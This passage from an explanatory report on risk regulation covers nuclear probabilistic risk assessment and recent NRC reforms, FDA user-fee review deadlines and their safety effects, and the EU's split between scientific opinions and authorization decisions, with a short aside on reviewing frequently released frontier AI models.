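Now suppose the generators usually fail because of flooding, and the same water often reaches the pump. If the pump fails half the time when the generators do, the answer becomes 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.5, or once in 4,000 years. The plant now misses the benchmark on this path alone, although its equipment hasn't changed. In March 1975, a technician looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety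 equipment of one reactor, including systems that were supposed to back each other up.

The first large study of this kind, which Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed for the AEC, concluded in 1975 that nuclear power was much less risky than fires, dam failures or plane crashes. Critics said it had missed many possible paths to an accident and that its executive summary claimed more than the data supported. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary. Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The control panel did not make the leak clear, so the operators cut the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had already found that small leaks and human error contributed heavily to risk, and the accident made regulators take the method more seriously.

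The NRC has since used risk estimates to find weak points, compare repairs and decide which rules matter most. But it also requires several layers of protection and a margin for error, because analysts cannot put a number on a failure they have not thought of. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows what can go wrong when officials rely on an estimate. In 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year and check for cracks in nozzles on top of the reactor vessel. The owner wanted more time, and the staff, partly because of a risk estimate, let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin metal liner to hold the pressure. The estimate had covered cracked nozzles but not corrosion of the steel around them.

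### What has changed since 2024

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 with support from both parties. The act directs the NRC to regulate efficiently, without unnecessarily limiting nuclear power or its benefits to society, but it does not replace the adequate-protection standard.

President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The order directed the NRC to revise all its regulations, set deadlines for licensing and consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. It criticized the agency for guarding against remote risks while ignoring harms such as air pollution from other energy sources. It also noted that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation. Regulation only partly explains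 that record, since high construction costs and cheap natural gas also discouraged utilities from building.

The pollution argument is serious, because a rule that prevents a nuclear plant may leave a coal plant running. However, the 1987 court decision limits how far the NRC can act on it. The agency can weigh benefits when considering extra safety measures, but an executive order cannot authorize it to accept less than adequate protection.

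The order also directed the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose of radiation, however small, adds a proportionate risk of cancer. The White House called the model scientifically unsound. In 2018 the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, a congressionally chartered expert body, reviewed 29 studies of exposed people and judged that most gave the model at least some support. As with the low-dose chemical risks in the Red Book, the data cannot show whether the model is correct at low doses, so regulators have to choose an assumption.

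In March 2026 the NRC finished a new licensing framework called Part 53, which applies to many kinds of reactor. POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) reports that TerraPower has already used one of its main elements for its Wyoming plant, a method for choosing design-basis accidents partly by how likely they are and how much harm they would do. The Long Mott review also used this method. The method gives risk assessment more influence, because the estimates help determine which accidents a company must design against.

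Another rule, from October 2026, lets applicants reuse test data and analyses from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects. NRC chairman Ho Nieh told senators that there was no sense in repeating good fuel tests, but did not directly answer their question about how the agency would check the data, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected that the departments accept different levels of risk and may classify some of the evidence. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and had added a statement that safety standards would not change, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Reusing data is reasonable if the staff can examine how the tests were done. Accepting the departments'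 safety conclusions would be riskier, because the Energy Department inherited the AEC's job of developing reactors.

The NRC has also narrowed its outside checks. Under hearing rules published in November 2026, objectors must identify the legal requirement that an application fails to meet. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that the agency dropped a proposal to make them argue the merits before a board had agreed to hear their claims. A separate rule would focus the advisory committee on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). Nieh says this puts the experts' time where it matters most. But the committee would also lose its regular reviews of NRC safety research and its right to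 a prompt reply when it recommends a new rule. The committee's 1960s warning about containment concerned large reactors in general, and a committee confined to new features of individual designs might be slower to raise a problem like that.

### Can the White House direct the Commission?

Congress gave NRC commissioners fixed five-year terms and let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who had spoken publicly about the importance of the agency's independence. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before, according to ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear*. At a meeting that summer, Energy Department lawyer Seth Cohen told colleagues to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do," according to records ProPublica obtained.

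In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), the Court left room for protection from such firings only at agencies that exercise no executive power. The case was not about the NRC, but NRC commissioners would have difficulty claiming that exception because their agency issues licenses and punishes violations.

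Chief Justice John Roberts argued that voters can hold the president responsible for an agency only if he can remove the people who run it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that Congress had deliberately kept fields such as nuclear safety at a distance from party politics, as Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026) report in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*. Both arguments have merit. A president can reasonably set energy policy and push an agency to work faster, but a commissioner who can be fired over a single license may hesitate to vote against it.

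Nieh maintains that the NRC remains independent, and told a June 2026 conference that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). Former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane disagrees, pointing to Japan, where years of collusion between the government and the owner of the Fukushima plant preceded the 2011 meltdowns. Staffing may matter as much as the power to fire commissioners. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months, many of them senior experts, and hired only 59.

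In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues find that recent reforms have made licensing more efficient, but warn that further changes could damage public confidence and the NRC's independence. The three advanced-reactor construction permits that the NRC issued in 2026 support the finding on efficiency, but they provide little evidence about safety because none of those reactors is running yet. Outsiders would also struggle to detect political pressure that discouraged staff from asking difficult questions, since the public record would show only a quick review with few objections.

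## What do deadlines, workload and user fees do to approval decisions?

The NRC lost hundreds of experienced staff in 2025 and 2026, while the White House was ordering it to decide faster. The FDA has worked under review deadlines since 1992, long enough for researchers to study how deadlines affect decisions. The FDA's deadlines came with money to hire more reviewers.

### The 1992 bargain

In the late 1980s, the FDA often took more than two years to approve a new drug. AIDS activists protested the delays, and the agency said it could not afford enough reviewers. Drug companies had long opposed paying fees because they feared the money would not speed up reviews. They agreed once the FDA accepted target times and Congress promised that fees would add to its funding for the agency, not replace it. Congress then passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, or PDUFA.

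The FDA now aims to finish 90 percent of standard reviews within ten months. For priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement over existing treatments, the goal is six months. If a drug has a new active ingredient, the review period starts only after a 60-day filing period, so the company waits about twelve months in total for a standard review and eight for a priority review. The FDA can meet the goal by either approving or rejecting the drug. If it misses the goal, the drug is not automatically approved, because Congress ended automatic approvals in 1962.

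KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Deadlines were only part of the reason. Congress's auditors found in 2002 that the FDA had increased its drug review staff by 77 percent in eight years. Companies also sent in better applications. The agency turned away 34 incomplete or poorly prepared ones in fiscal year 1993 and six in 1996.

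A drug company pays the FDA a fee when it applies for approval and annual fees on drugs it already sells. The fee for an application with clinical data was $4.3 million in fiscal year 2025, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The FDA raised it to about $4.7 million for fiscal year 2026. Fees covered about half the cost of drug reviews in 2008 and roughly 65 percent by 2011. Counting its other fee programs, the FDA now gets about half its total budget from the companies it regulates.

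User fees give the FDA little reason to approve a particular drug, although critics worry that the money makes the agency too friendly to industry. A company pays the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug. Annual fees also add little incentive, because the FDA sets a total revenue target and divides it among the companies.

Industry has more influence when the program comes up for renewal every five years. The FDA negotiates its goals with drug companies, then sends the agreement to Congress. The current program expires in September 2027, and without a new law the agency can't keep collecting the fees. The two sides finished technical talks in May 2026, according to American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII* (2026). When FDA staff told patient and consumer groups that negotiations had closed, the groups asked for briefings on the technical content and asked whether the agency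 would publish its recommended changes to the law. The agency agreed only to consider both requests.

The proposed agreement, published in August, covers fiscal years 2028 through 2032. According to *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026), a summary by the biotechnology trade group BIO, it keeps the existing review timelines and adds outside assessments of why applications succeed or fail in their first round of review. The FDA could also extend a deadline once at its own discretion, according to *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The public had until October 16 to comment. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, cautions that the text may still change and that Congress makes the final decision.

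### Approvals just before a deadline

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, and his co-authors Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of drugs that the FDA had approved under the new deadlines. Of the drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, 14 percent later received a black-box warning, the strongest kind on a drug label, or left the market for safety reasons. The figure for drugs approved at other times was 3 percent.

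The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, FDA official Douglas Throckmorton added that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's records had missed some too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15 percent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 percent of 226 others.

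Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few errors could noticeably change the result. In the corrected data, only 28 percent of the drugs fall near a deadline, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority". The two sides probably classified the drugs differently.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) first tested whether deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. It used records on 1,034 drugs approved from 1950 through 2008 to calculate the chance that a drug still under review would be approved in a given month. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, that chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen by a factor of nearly twelve. Drugs submitted before 1993 showed no such peak.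 When the deadline for standard drugs moved from twelve months to ten in 1997, approvals in the tenth month jumped. The peak moved with the deadline, which is strong evidence that the deadlines caused it.

The evidence on safety is weaker. Among 337 drugs approved after 1992, the odds of a later black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for those approved in the last two months before a deadline. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high, but withdrawals are rare, and the paper's standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.5 to 32. A plausible explanation is that reviewers run out of time for the last steps, such as writing the label warnings and consulting outside experts. FDA staff complained about both in a 2003 government survey.

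Another possible explanation is that reviewers approve the easy drugs early and argue about the difficult ones until the deadline. Drugs approved near the deadline would then have more safety problems even if nobody rushed. Carpenter and his colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status and novelty, and the company's experience, but they had no record of how worried the reviewers were about each drug. They acknowledged that their method could not rule out such hidden differences.

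Three economists, including Clark Nardinelli of the FDA, reexamined the link with corrected data and more control variables and found it "neither robust nor statistically significant" (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, *Time Enough for Safety*). The FDA had an obvious interest in that result, but its economists also knew the agency's records well.

In a later study of a different set of drugs, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Products approved near a deadline had later safety events at 1.9 times the rate of the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). These events included withdrawals, new black-box warnings and FDA safety announcements. However, products reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others. This would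 be expected if easy applications go through quickly, and it suggests that a short review is not dangerous in itself.

Removing deadlines might not stop the rushing either. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in several countries approve unusually many drugs in December and at the end of each month, although no formal deadline falls then. December accounted for about 15 percent of US approvals, compared with the 8 percent expected if approvals were spread evenly. Patients later reported more harm from drugs approved during these surges, and the paper found no sign that the December drugs were harder to review. An FDA spokesperson responded that almost 40 percent of approvals had come in December in the years before the fee law, and that the agency had since spread them out more (*FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines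 doubles adverse patient effects*, Becker's Hospital Review). Deadlines for individual drugs may therefore have replaced one large year-end rush with many smaller ones.

### Was the extra speed worth it?

The economist Mary Olson studied the length of reviews rather than how close approvals came to a deadline. In studies published in 2002 and 2008, she found that drugs reviewed faster later drew more reports of serious side effects, including hospitalizations and deaths. She adjusted for differences among the drugs and their patients, but the FDA deliberately reviews drugs for very ill people fastest, and those patients may do badly for reasons that no adjustment fully captures. Doctors and companies also report only some of the side effects they see, and may watch a new kind of drug more closely.

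Faster approval also helps people. In a 2005 working paper, Tomas Philipson and three co-authors estimated that earlier access to drugs under the fee law had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000 years. They inferred the benefits largely from drug sales and did not follow patients to see who lived longer. Their estimate of harm also left out drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings. Even so, their calculation illustrates how a deadline can cause some bad approvals and still do more good than harm.

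The fee law combined deadlines with hiring, so these studies cannot fully separate the effects of the two. According to Psychiatric Times, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn argued that relying more on staff and less on deadlines would keep reviews just as efficient without the added safety risk. Nobody has tested that directly, but the arithmetic of queues shows why staffing matters so much.

### A queue of applications

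Suppose a review team can finish an average of 12 applications a year, working on one at a time. Applications arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. In the simplest mathematical model of such a queue, the average time from application to decision, in years, is:

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

| Applications per year | Average time to a decision | Average number waiting or under review |
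|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 months | 1 |
| 9 | 4 months | 3 |
| 10 | 6 months | 5 |
| 11 | 12 months | 11 |

The team spends an average of one month on each application in every row, so the rest of the time is waiting. Going from 9 applications a year to 11 adds 22 percent to the workload but triples the time to a decision. Even at 11, the team has some spare capacity, but not enough to recover quickly when several applications arrive together or one is difficult.

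Now suppose the team has 11 applications a year and its managers demand an average of four months. The team needs the capacity to review 14 applications a year. The agency can hire enough people to do about 17 percent more work, which is what PDUFA paid for, or the existing reviewers can spend about 14 percent less time on each application. A deadline without new staff pushes reviewers toward spending less time.

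Staff cuts have the same effect as extra applications. If the team receives 9 applications a year and its capacity falls from 12 to 10, the average time rises from four months to a year. In April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services began cutting about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said drug reviewers would keep their jobs, but reviewers also depend on people who arrange meetings, manage documents and handle policy questions. That June, the drug company KalVista said the FDA would miss the deadline for its drug for hereditary angioedema, a swelling disorder, because of a heavy workload and limited resources. The agency missed the deadline, finished the review and approved the drug a few weeks after the company's announcement. A single case can't show that the cuts caused the delay.

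In June 2025, the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, under which it aims to decide on an application in one to two months. Companies send in manufacturing data and a draft label early, and senior officials from several offices then meet to consider the application. The FDA can choose products for reasons unrelated to how easy they are to review, such as lower prices or domestic manufacturing. Early submission saves some time, but unless the agency adds staff, moving one application to the front of the line makes the others wait longer.

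### Hourly fees for reactors

The NRC also charges companies for reviews, but it bills by the hour. In fiscal year 2025 the standard rate was $318 per hour of staff time. The ADVANCE Act created a lower rate for companies applying to build advanced reactors. That rate started at $148 in October 2025.

Hourly billing gives a company good reason to submit a complete application and answer questions promptly. But the agency has less reason to hurry, because the company keeps paying if the review runs long. The FDA has an incentive to finish quickly, since it collects the same application fee however many hours its reviewers work.

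NuScale Power said it spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labor preparing its application for the first small modular reactor to go through NRC certification. The NRC accepted the application in March 2017, and its staff finished their technical review about 42 months later, in August 2020. Most of the money went to producing the evidence rather than to the agency, since even 100,000 hours of NRC staff time would come to about $32 million at the 2025 rate. NuScale would have needed some of the engineering work behind that evidence in any case. The NRC approved a more powerful version of the design in May 2025, after less than two years, partly because it had already reviewed a similar reactor.

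Executive Order 14300 gave the NRC a maximum of 18 months to make final decisions on new reactors, and called for caps on hourly fees to enforce the deadlines. Once a review reaches its cap, the NRC would have to find other money for any further work. That discourages needless questions, but it could also discourage necessary ones, and a reviewer often can't tell the two apart until the company answers. The NRC met the 18-month target for the Long Mott permit, whose application it accepted in May 2025. Researchers can't study the effects of this deadline as they did the FDA's, because reactor accidents are too rare.

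### AI models change faster than reviews

Frontier AI developers release new models much faster than drug or reactor companies bring out new products. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the leading model had changed 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change about six times during a standard ten-month drug review and more than ten times during an 18-month reactor review.

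A ten-month delay is fairly short compared with the time a successful drug is on sale or the 60 years a reactor may run. For an AI developer, the same delay could last as long as the entire period in which its model was the best available, which would give the developer a strong reason to press for a quick answer. But a model may stay in use long after it loses the lead, so a slow review could still prevent harm. Reviewers could save time on a model that closely resembles an earlier one, as the NRC did with NuScale's second design.

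The queue formula gives a rough estimate of the capacity that faster reviews would need. Seventeen changes in 29 months is about seven a year. A single team that reviewed only those models, and finished in an average of four weeks, would need capacity for about 20 reviews a year. It would be busy only about a third of the time, which would look wasteful in an ordinary budget. A fee for each review might not pay for the idle weeks, so an annual charge on developers would suit the work better. PDUFA has moved toward annual charges. Since fiscal year 2018, annual fees on approved drugs have been set to supply about 80 percent of its revenue.

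## Why does the EU separate scientific opinions from authorization decisions?

The FDA and the NRC each judge the evidence on a product and decide whether to permit it. The European Union gives those two jobs to different bodies. Its scientific agencies write opinions on new drugs and foods, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, makes the legal decision after consulting the member states' governments.

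The EU separates the two partly for constitutional reasons. In *Meroni* (1958), the court of the European Coal and Steel Community, the EU's forerunner, ruled that the Community's executive could not hand broad policy discretion to bodies the treaties had not created. EU lawyers long took this to rule out an agency like the FDA. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which opened in 1995, therefore assesses drugs but does not authorize them. The EU's top court relaxed the rule somewhat in 2014, but many newer bodies still only advise, including the scientific panel under the EU's AI Act. For food, a scandal over beef gave the EU another reason to keep scientific assessment separate from authorization.

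### BSE and the 2002 food law

In 1986 British veterinarians identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle that spread through feed containing the remains of infected animals. Britain's agriculture ministry had to support farmers as well as keep food safe, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Ministers repeatedly told the public that beef was safe. But in March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the most likely cause of a new fatal brain disease in ten people. The human disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

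The European Commission banned exports of British beef a week after the announcement. Britain sued and lost in *Case C-180/96* (1998), in which the Court of Justice of the European Communities held that authorities can act against an uncertain danger to health without waiting for full proof. But a European Parliament inquiry concluded in 1997 that the Commission itself had put the beef market ahead of public health, and that British officials and scientists had too much influence on the EU committee that advised on the disease. The Commission then moved its scientific committees out of the departments that managed agriculture and industry.

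In 2000 the Commission proposed an independent food authority, but argued that giving it the power to regulate would weaken democratic accountability. Governments and the European Parliament agreed. The General Food Law, *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002*, created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in 2002 to provide scientific advice. Article 6 requires risk assessment to be independent, objective and transparent. The officials who manage the risk must take EFSA's opinions into account, but can also consider other legitimate factors, such as ethics, cost, tradition and whether inspectors could enforce a rule.

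The Red Book committee had advised American agencies against this arrangement, partly because it could leave policy choices to scientists who did not answer to voters. Europeans had just seen the opposite problem, in which officials who wanted to protect a market had too much control over the science.

### How a drug gets authorized

A company applies to the EMA for a single authorization that covers the whole EU. National drug agencies do most of the scientific work. The EMA's drug committee, the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use, has a member from each EU country, and it picks two of them as rapporteurs to lead each review. Teams at their national agencies examine the company's trial and manufacturing data and circulate their first reports by about day 80. By day 120, the committee sends the company a list of questions and stops the clock until the company answers. The committee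 must give its opinion within 210 days, but this limit excludes the time when the clock is stopped, so the full review often takes more than a year.

The committee can adopt an opinion by majority vote. If the opinion is negative, the company can ask for a re-examination, which new rapporteurs lead using only the original data. The Commission then drafts a decision and consults the Standing Committee on Medicinal Products for Human Use, which represents the member states' governments. According to Pink Sheet's *European CHMP Opinions and MAA Updates*, the Commission usually issues its final, legally binding decision within 67 days of the opinion.

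The Commission seldom departs from the EMA's advice. In *Supranational regulatory agencies between independence and control* (2007), the political scientists Thomas Gehring and Sebastian Krapohl concluded that the agency formally advises but in practice dominates the decision. They explain that the layers of oversight restrict politicians and officials more than they restrict the agency, as long as the agency's scientific case is convincing.

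The case of Orphacol, a drug for two rare liver disorders, shows how those restrictions work. Doctors had diagnosed only 90 patients when its French maker applied for authorization in 2009. The EMA's committee twice recommended approval, but the Commission wanted to refuse because the company had not supplied full trial data. Governments opposed the draft refusal in two committees in late 2011, but the Commission refused authorization in May 2012. The General Court of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission's decision refusing to grant a marketing* (2013) reports that the judges annulled the refusal. They accepted that the drug's active ingredient, cholic acid, had been in medical use long enough to replace the usual trials, and that a controlled trial would have been unethical because untreated patients could die. The Commission authorized Orphacol in September 2013,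 as Agence Europe's *CTRS intends to pursue Commission over Orphacol* (2013) reports.

### Lecanemab

Lecanemab, an Alzheimer's antibody that followed aducanumab, had much more difficulty getting EU authorization than most drugs. In its main trial of 1,795 patients, those on lecanemab worsened by 0.45 points less over 18 months than those on placebo, on the 18-point scale Biogen had used for aducanumab. Scans showed brain swelling in about 13 percent of patients on the drug and 2 percent of those on placebo.

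Eisai, which led lecanemab's development with Biogen, applied to the EMA for marketing authorization in early 2023. The committee planned to question the company on March 19, 2024, but five days earlier the EU's top court issued a ruling that affected how the EMA handles its outside experts' competing interests. Alzheimer Europe's *Lecanemab deliberations regarding the Marketing Authorisation Application in the EU have been* (2024) reports that the hearing did not go ahead as a result. That July, the committee advised against approval, judging that the drug's small benefit did not outweigh the risk of swelling and bleeding.

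Eisai asked for a re-examination. Such requests rarely succeed, according to BioPharma Dive, but this one did because the committee considered a narrower group of patients. People with two copies of a gene variant called ApoE4 face the greatest danger. In the trial, about a third of these patients had brain swelling on lecanemab, compared with about 9 percent of the other patients taking it. On November 14, 2024, the committee recommended lecanemab for people with one copy or none. Alzheimer Europe (2025) noted in a letter to the EU's health commissioner that the committee reached this opinion by majority vote.

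In January 2025 the Commission asked the committee to consider new safety information (BioSpace, *Biogen, Eisai Continue Leqembi's European Rally as CHMP Reaffirms Positive Opinion*, 2025). The Commission also asked whether the drug's risk-management measures were clear enough for doctors to follow. The committee saw no need to change its opinion (European Medicines Agency, *Approval of the marketing authorisation for Leqembi (lecanemab)*, 2025).

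The governments could not agree either. Approval required a qualified majority of at least 55 percent of member states representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The Standing Committee failed to reach one on March 21. Alzheimer Europe's *After Appeal Committee "no opinion" on lecanemab for the treatment of Alzheimer's* (2025) explains that the Appeal Committee, where governments vote again on disputed drafts, also failed on April 7, so the decision returned to the Commission. On April 15 Eisai and Biogen's *Leqembi (lecanemab) is the first medicine that slows progression of early Alzheimer's* (2025) announced that the Commission had authorized the drug.

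The Commission took 152 days to act on the November opinion, more than twice the usual time, and authorized lecanemab for the same group of patients that the EMA's committee had recommended. The FDA had fully approved the drug in July 2023, and part of Europe's lag came from the EMA's own review. The narrower European approval may well protect some patients, but the EMA's scientists set that limit, not the governments. The delay also did little for accountability. Alzheimer's Disease International's *European Commission appeals board unable to reach verdict on lecanemab* (2025) quotes the Commission's record of the appeal meeting, which gives the outcome of the votes but not how each country voted.

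### How a genetically modified crop gets authorized

A company needs EU authorization to sell genetically modified (GM) maize, even if it only wants to import the grain for animal feed. A panel of independent scientists at EFSA compares the maize with a conventional variety. They check its nutrients, whether any new protein could be toxic or cause allergies, and how the plant might affect wildlife. EFSA aims to finish within six months, but like the EMA, it pauses the deadline when the scientists need more data, and reviews often take years.

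The Commission then sends a draft decision to a committee of the member states. As with lecanemab, governments need a qualified majority either to approve the draft or to reject it, so an abstention makes both outcomes less likely. For example, Germany, France, Italy and Austria together have almost half of the EU's population. If they abstain, the other 23 countries cannot reach the required 65 percent, even if they all vote the same way. The draft then goes to an appeal committee with the same voting rule, and if that committee also fails to agree, the Commission decides.

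That fallback has become the normal route for GM crops. In 2015 the Commission reported that it had adopted every authorization under the EU's 2003 law on GM food without a supporting opinion from the member states. It has generally authorized imports that EFSA considered safe. It tried to change the system in 2015 by proposing to let countries ban the use of imported GM food and feed that the EU had authorized, but the European Parliament rejected the idea. In 2017 it proposed not counting abstentions and publishing how each country voted on appeal, but that plan stalled.

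Growing GM crops in Europe has been more difficult than importing them. Pioneer, an American seed company, applied in 2001 to sell an insect-resistant maize called 1507 to European farmers. EFSA gave a favorable opinion in 2005, but the Commission kept asking the agency further questions. In 2013 the General Court ruled that the Commission had failed to act. The judges warned that it could not keep asking EFSA for opinions while it waited for new data (quoted in García Molyneux, *Orphacol*, 2013). When ministers finally considered the maize in February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed it. They fell short of the majority needed to block it, but the Commission still did not authorize the crop.

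The Commission departs from EFSA's advice on GM crops mainly by postponing decisions, which a count of outright refusals would miss.

### Why governments fight over crops more than drugs

The EMA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, so a positive opinion already amounts to a recommendation to approve. EFSA assesses whether a GM crop is safe, but does not weigh any benefit to farmers or shoppers. Governments can accept that a crop is safe and still oppose it because they dislike the companies that sell it, want to protect organic farmers or know that voters object. EU food law gives them more room to act on such reasons than drug law, which centers on quality, safety and effectiveness.

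The public also sees the products differently. Patients may campaign for a new drug, as Alzheimer's groups did for lecanemab. Most GM crops sold in Europe end up in animal feed, and shoppers notice little benefit.

National regulators also play a larger part in the EMA's work than in EFSA's. By the time a government votes on a drug, a scientist from its own agency has usually sat on the committee that recommended it. EFSA's panel members serve as individual experts rather than national representatives. Governments also decide which drugs their health systems pay for, so a minister who doubts a drug's value can let the EU authorize it and then refuse to fund it. They had no similar option for GM crops until 2015, when the EU let them ban cultivation on their own territory. More than half soon used this power, which suggests that many governments had objected less to EFSA's science than to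 losing control of the decision.

### What the Pfizer ruling requires

The Commission and the member states can overrule the scientists, but the EU's courts have set conditions for doing so. The main case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Danish officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people, which could make related human medicines less effective. The EU's Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats, but the committee replied that the study added nothing new. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics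 as growth promoters anyway.

Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, argued that the Council had disregarded its own experts, but in September 2002 the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) upheld the ban. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) explains that the judges treated the committee as purely advisory. Its members had scientific expertise, but voters had given them no authority to decide what risks society should accept. However, an institution that rejects a scientific opinion must give reasons "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion".

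The Council passed this test partly by relying on parts of the committee's analysis, though it drew a different conclusion and added several other studies. The judges asked whether the Council had made an obvious error, and did not decide which scientists were right. They noted that the Council had good reason to act early because antibiotic resistance is almost impossible to reverse. They also said that the animal nutrition committee's brief dismissal of the rat study did not count as a scientific opinion because it gave no reasons.

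The Court of First Instance's judgment in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), decided on the same day, concerned another of the banned antibiotics and describes the division of work more precisely. Political institutions decide what probability and severity of harm society will not accept. Experts then give them enough information about the product to judge whether it exceeds that threshold. The institutions cannot demand zero risk, because no scientist could prove that a product carries none, and they cannot act on pure conjecture.

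The Pfizer rule makes it harder for politicians to invent a scientific excuse for a decision they wanted anyway. But it also encourages the Commission to follow its agencies, because the Commission has few scientists of its own who could write a rival assessment of a drug or a crop. Companies can also get EU courts to hear their challenges more easily than campaign groups can, so the Commission often runs more legal risk by refusing a product its agencies supported than by authorizing it.

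### Does the split work?

Supporters say the split keeps politics out of the science and leaves value choices to people who answer to voters. The first argument is stronger, because EFSA and the EMA publish their opinions, so a Commission official who disagrees must do so openly. In the Orphacol case, this let a court compare the Commission's reasons with the scientists' and find the Commission's inadequate. Under a system like the FDA's, senior officials can overrule their reviewers inside the agency, as critics believe they did with aducanumab. The public may then struggle to tell whether the final judgment was scientific or political.

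Companies can still influence scientists who are separated from politicians. Both agencies rely heavily on studies that applicants pay for, and the EMA gets about 90 percent of its budget from industry fees. The EMA also advises companies on their trials before they apply. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, called for more transparency about those contacts and for different experts to handle the advice and the later review where possible. EFSA gets its money from the EU budget. Since 2021, companies have had to notify EFSA when they commission studies for an application, which makes it harder for them to hide an unfavorable result.

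The claim about accountability is weaker. Governments that abstain on GM crops can tell voters that the Commission made the decision, the Commission can say that it followed EFSA, and EFSA can say that it only gives advice. Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker complained in 2016 that governments had left the Commission to decide on the weedkiller glyphosate because they could not agree. The Commission answers to the European Parliament, which can dismiss it but is very unlikely to do so over the authorization of a single crop.

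Critics also say that the Commission rubber-stamps what the scientists recommend. Agreement alone does not prove this, since a well-argued opinion should usually persuade the Commission. The objection is serious when the opinion contains a value judgment that politicians were supposed to make. In July 2024 the EMA's committee had to decide whether a 0.45-point benefit justified the risk of brain swelling. Trial data could show the size of both, but not how much risk a patient should accept for a slightly slower decline. The committee's scientists made that judgment, and the Commission later accepted their revised answer.

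EFSA's opinions contain less obvious judgments of the same kind. When its scientists conclude that a crop is "unlikely" to harm people or wildlife, they have also decided how low the probability of harm must be and how much testing they need before reaching that conclusion. The Red Book committee had predicted this, and the EU's separation of scientific opinions from authorization decisions has not prevented it.

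Politicians can make some of these choices themselves by setting the threshold in advance. In 1980 European governments limited each pesticide in drinking water to 0.1 micrograms per liter. They wanted almost no pesticides in the water, so they chose a figure close to the smallest amount that laboratories could then detect. A laboratory can test a sample against that limit without deciding how much risk people should accept. Nobody has found a comparable number for a new drug or a GM crop, where the evidence comes from many studies that measure different things.

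## What happens when a body classifies hazards but cannot regulate?

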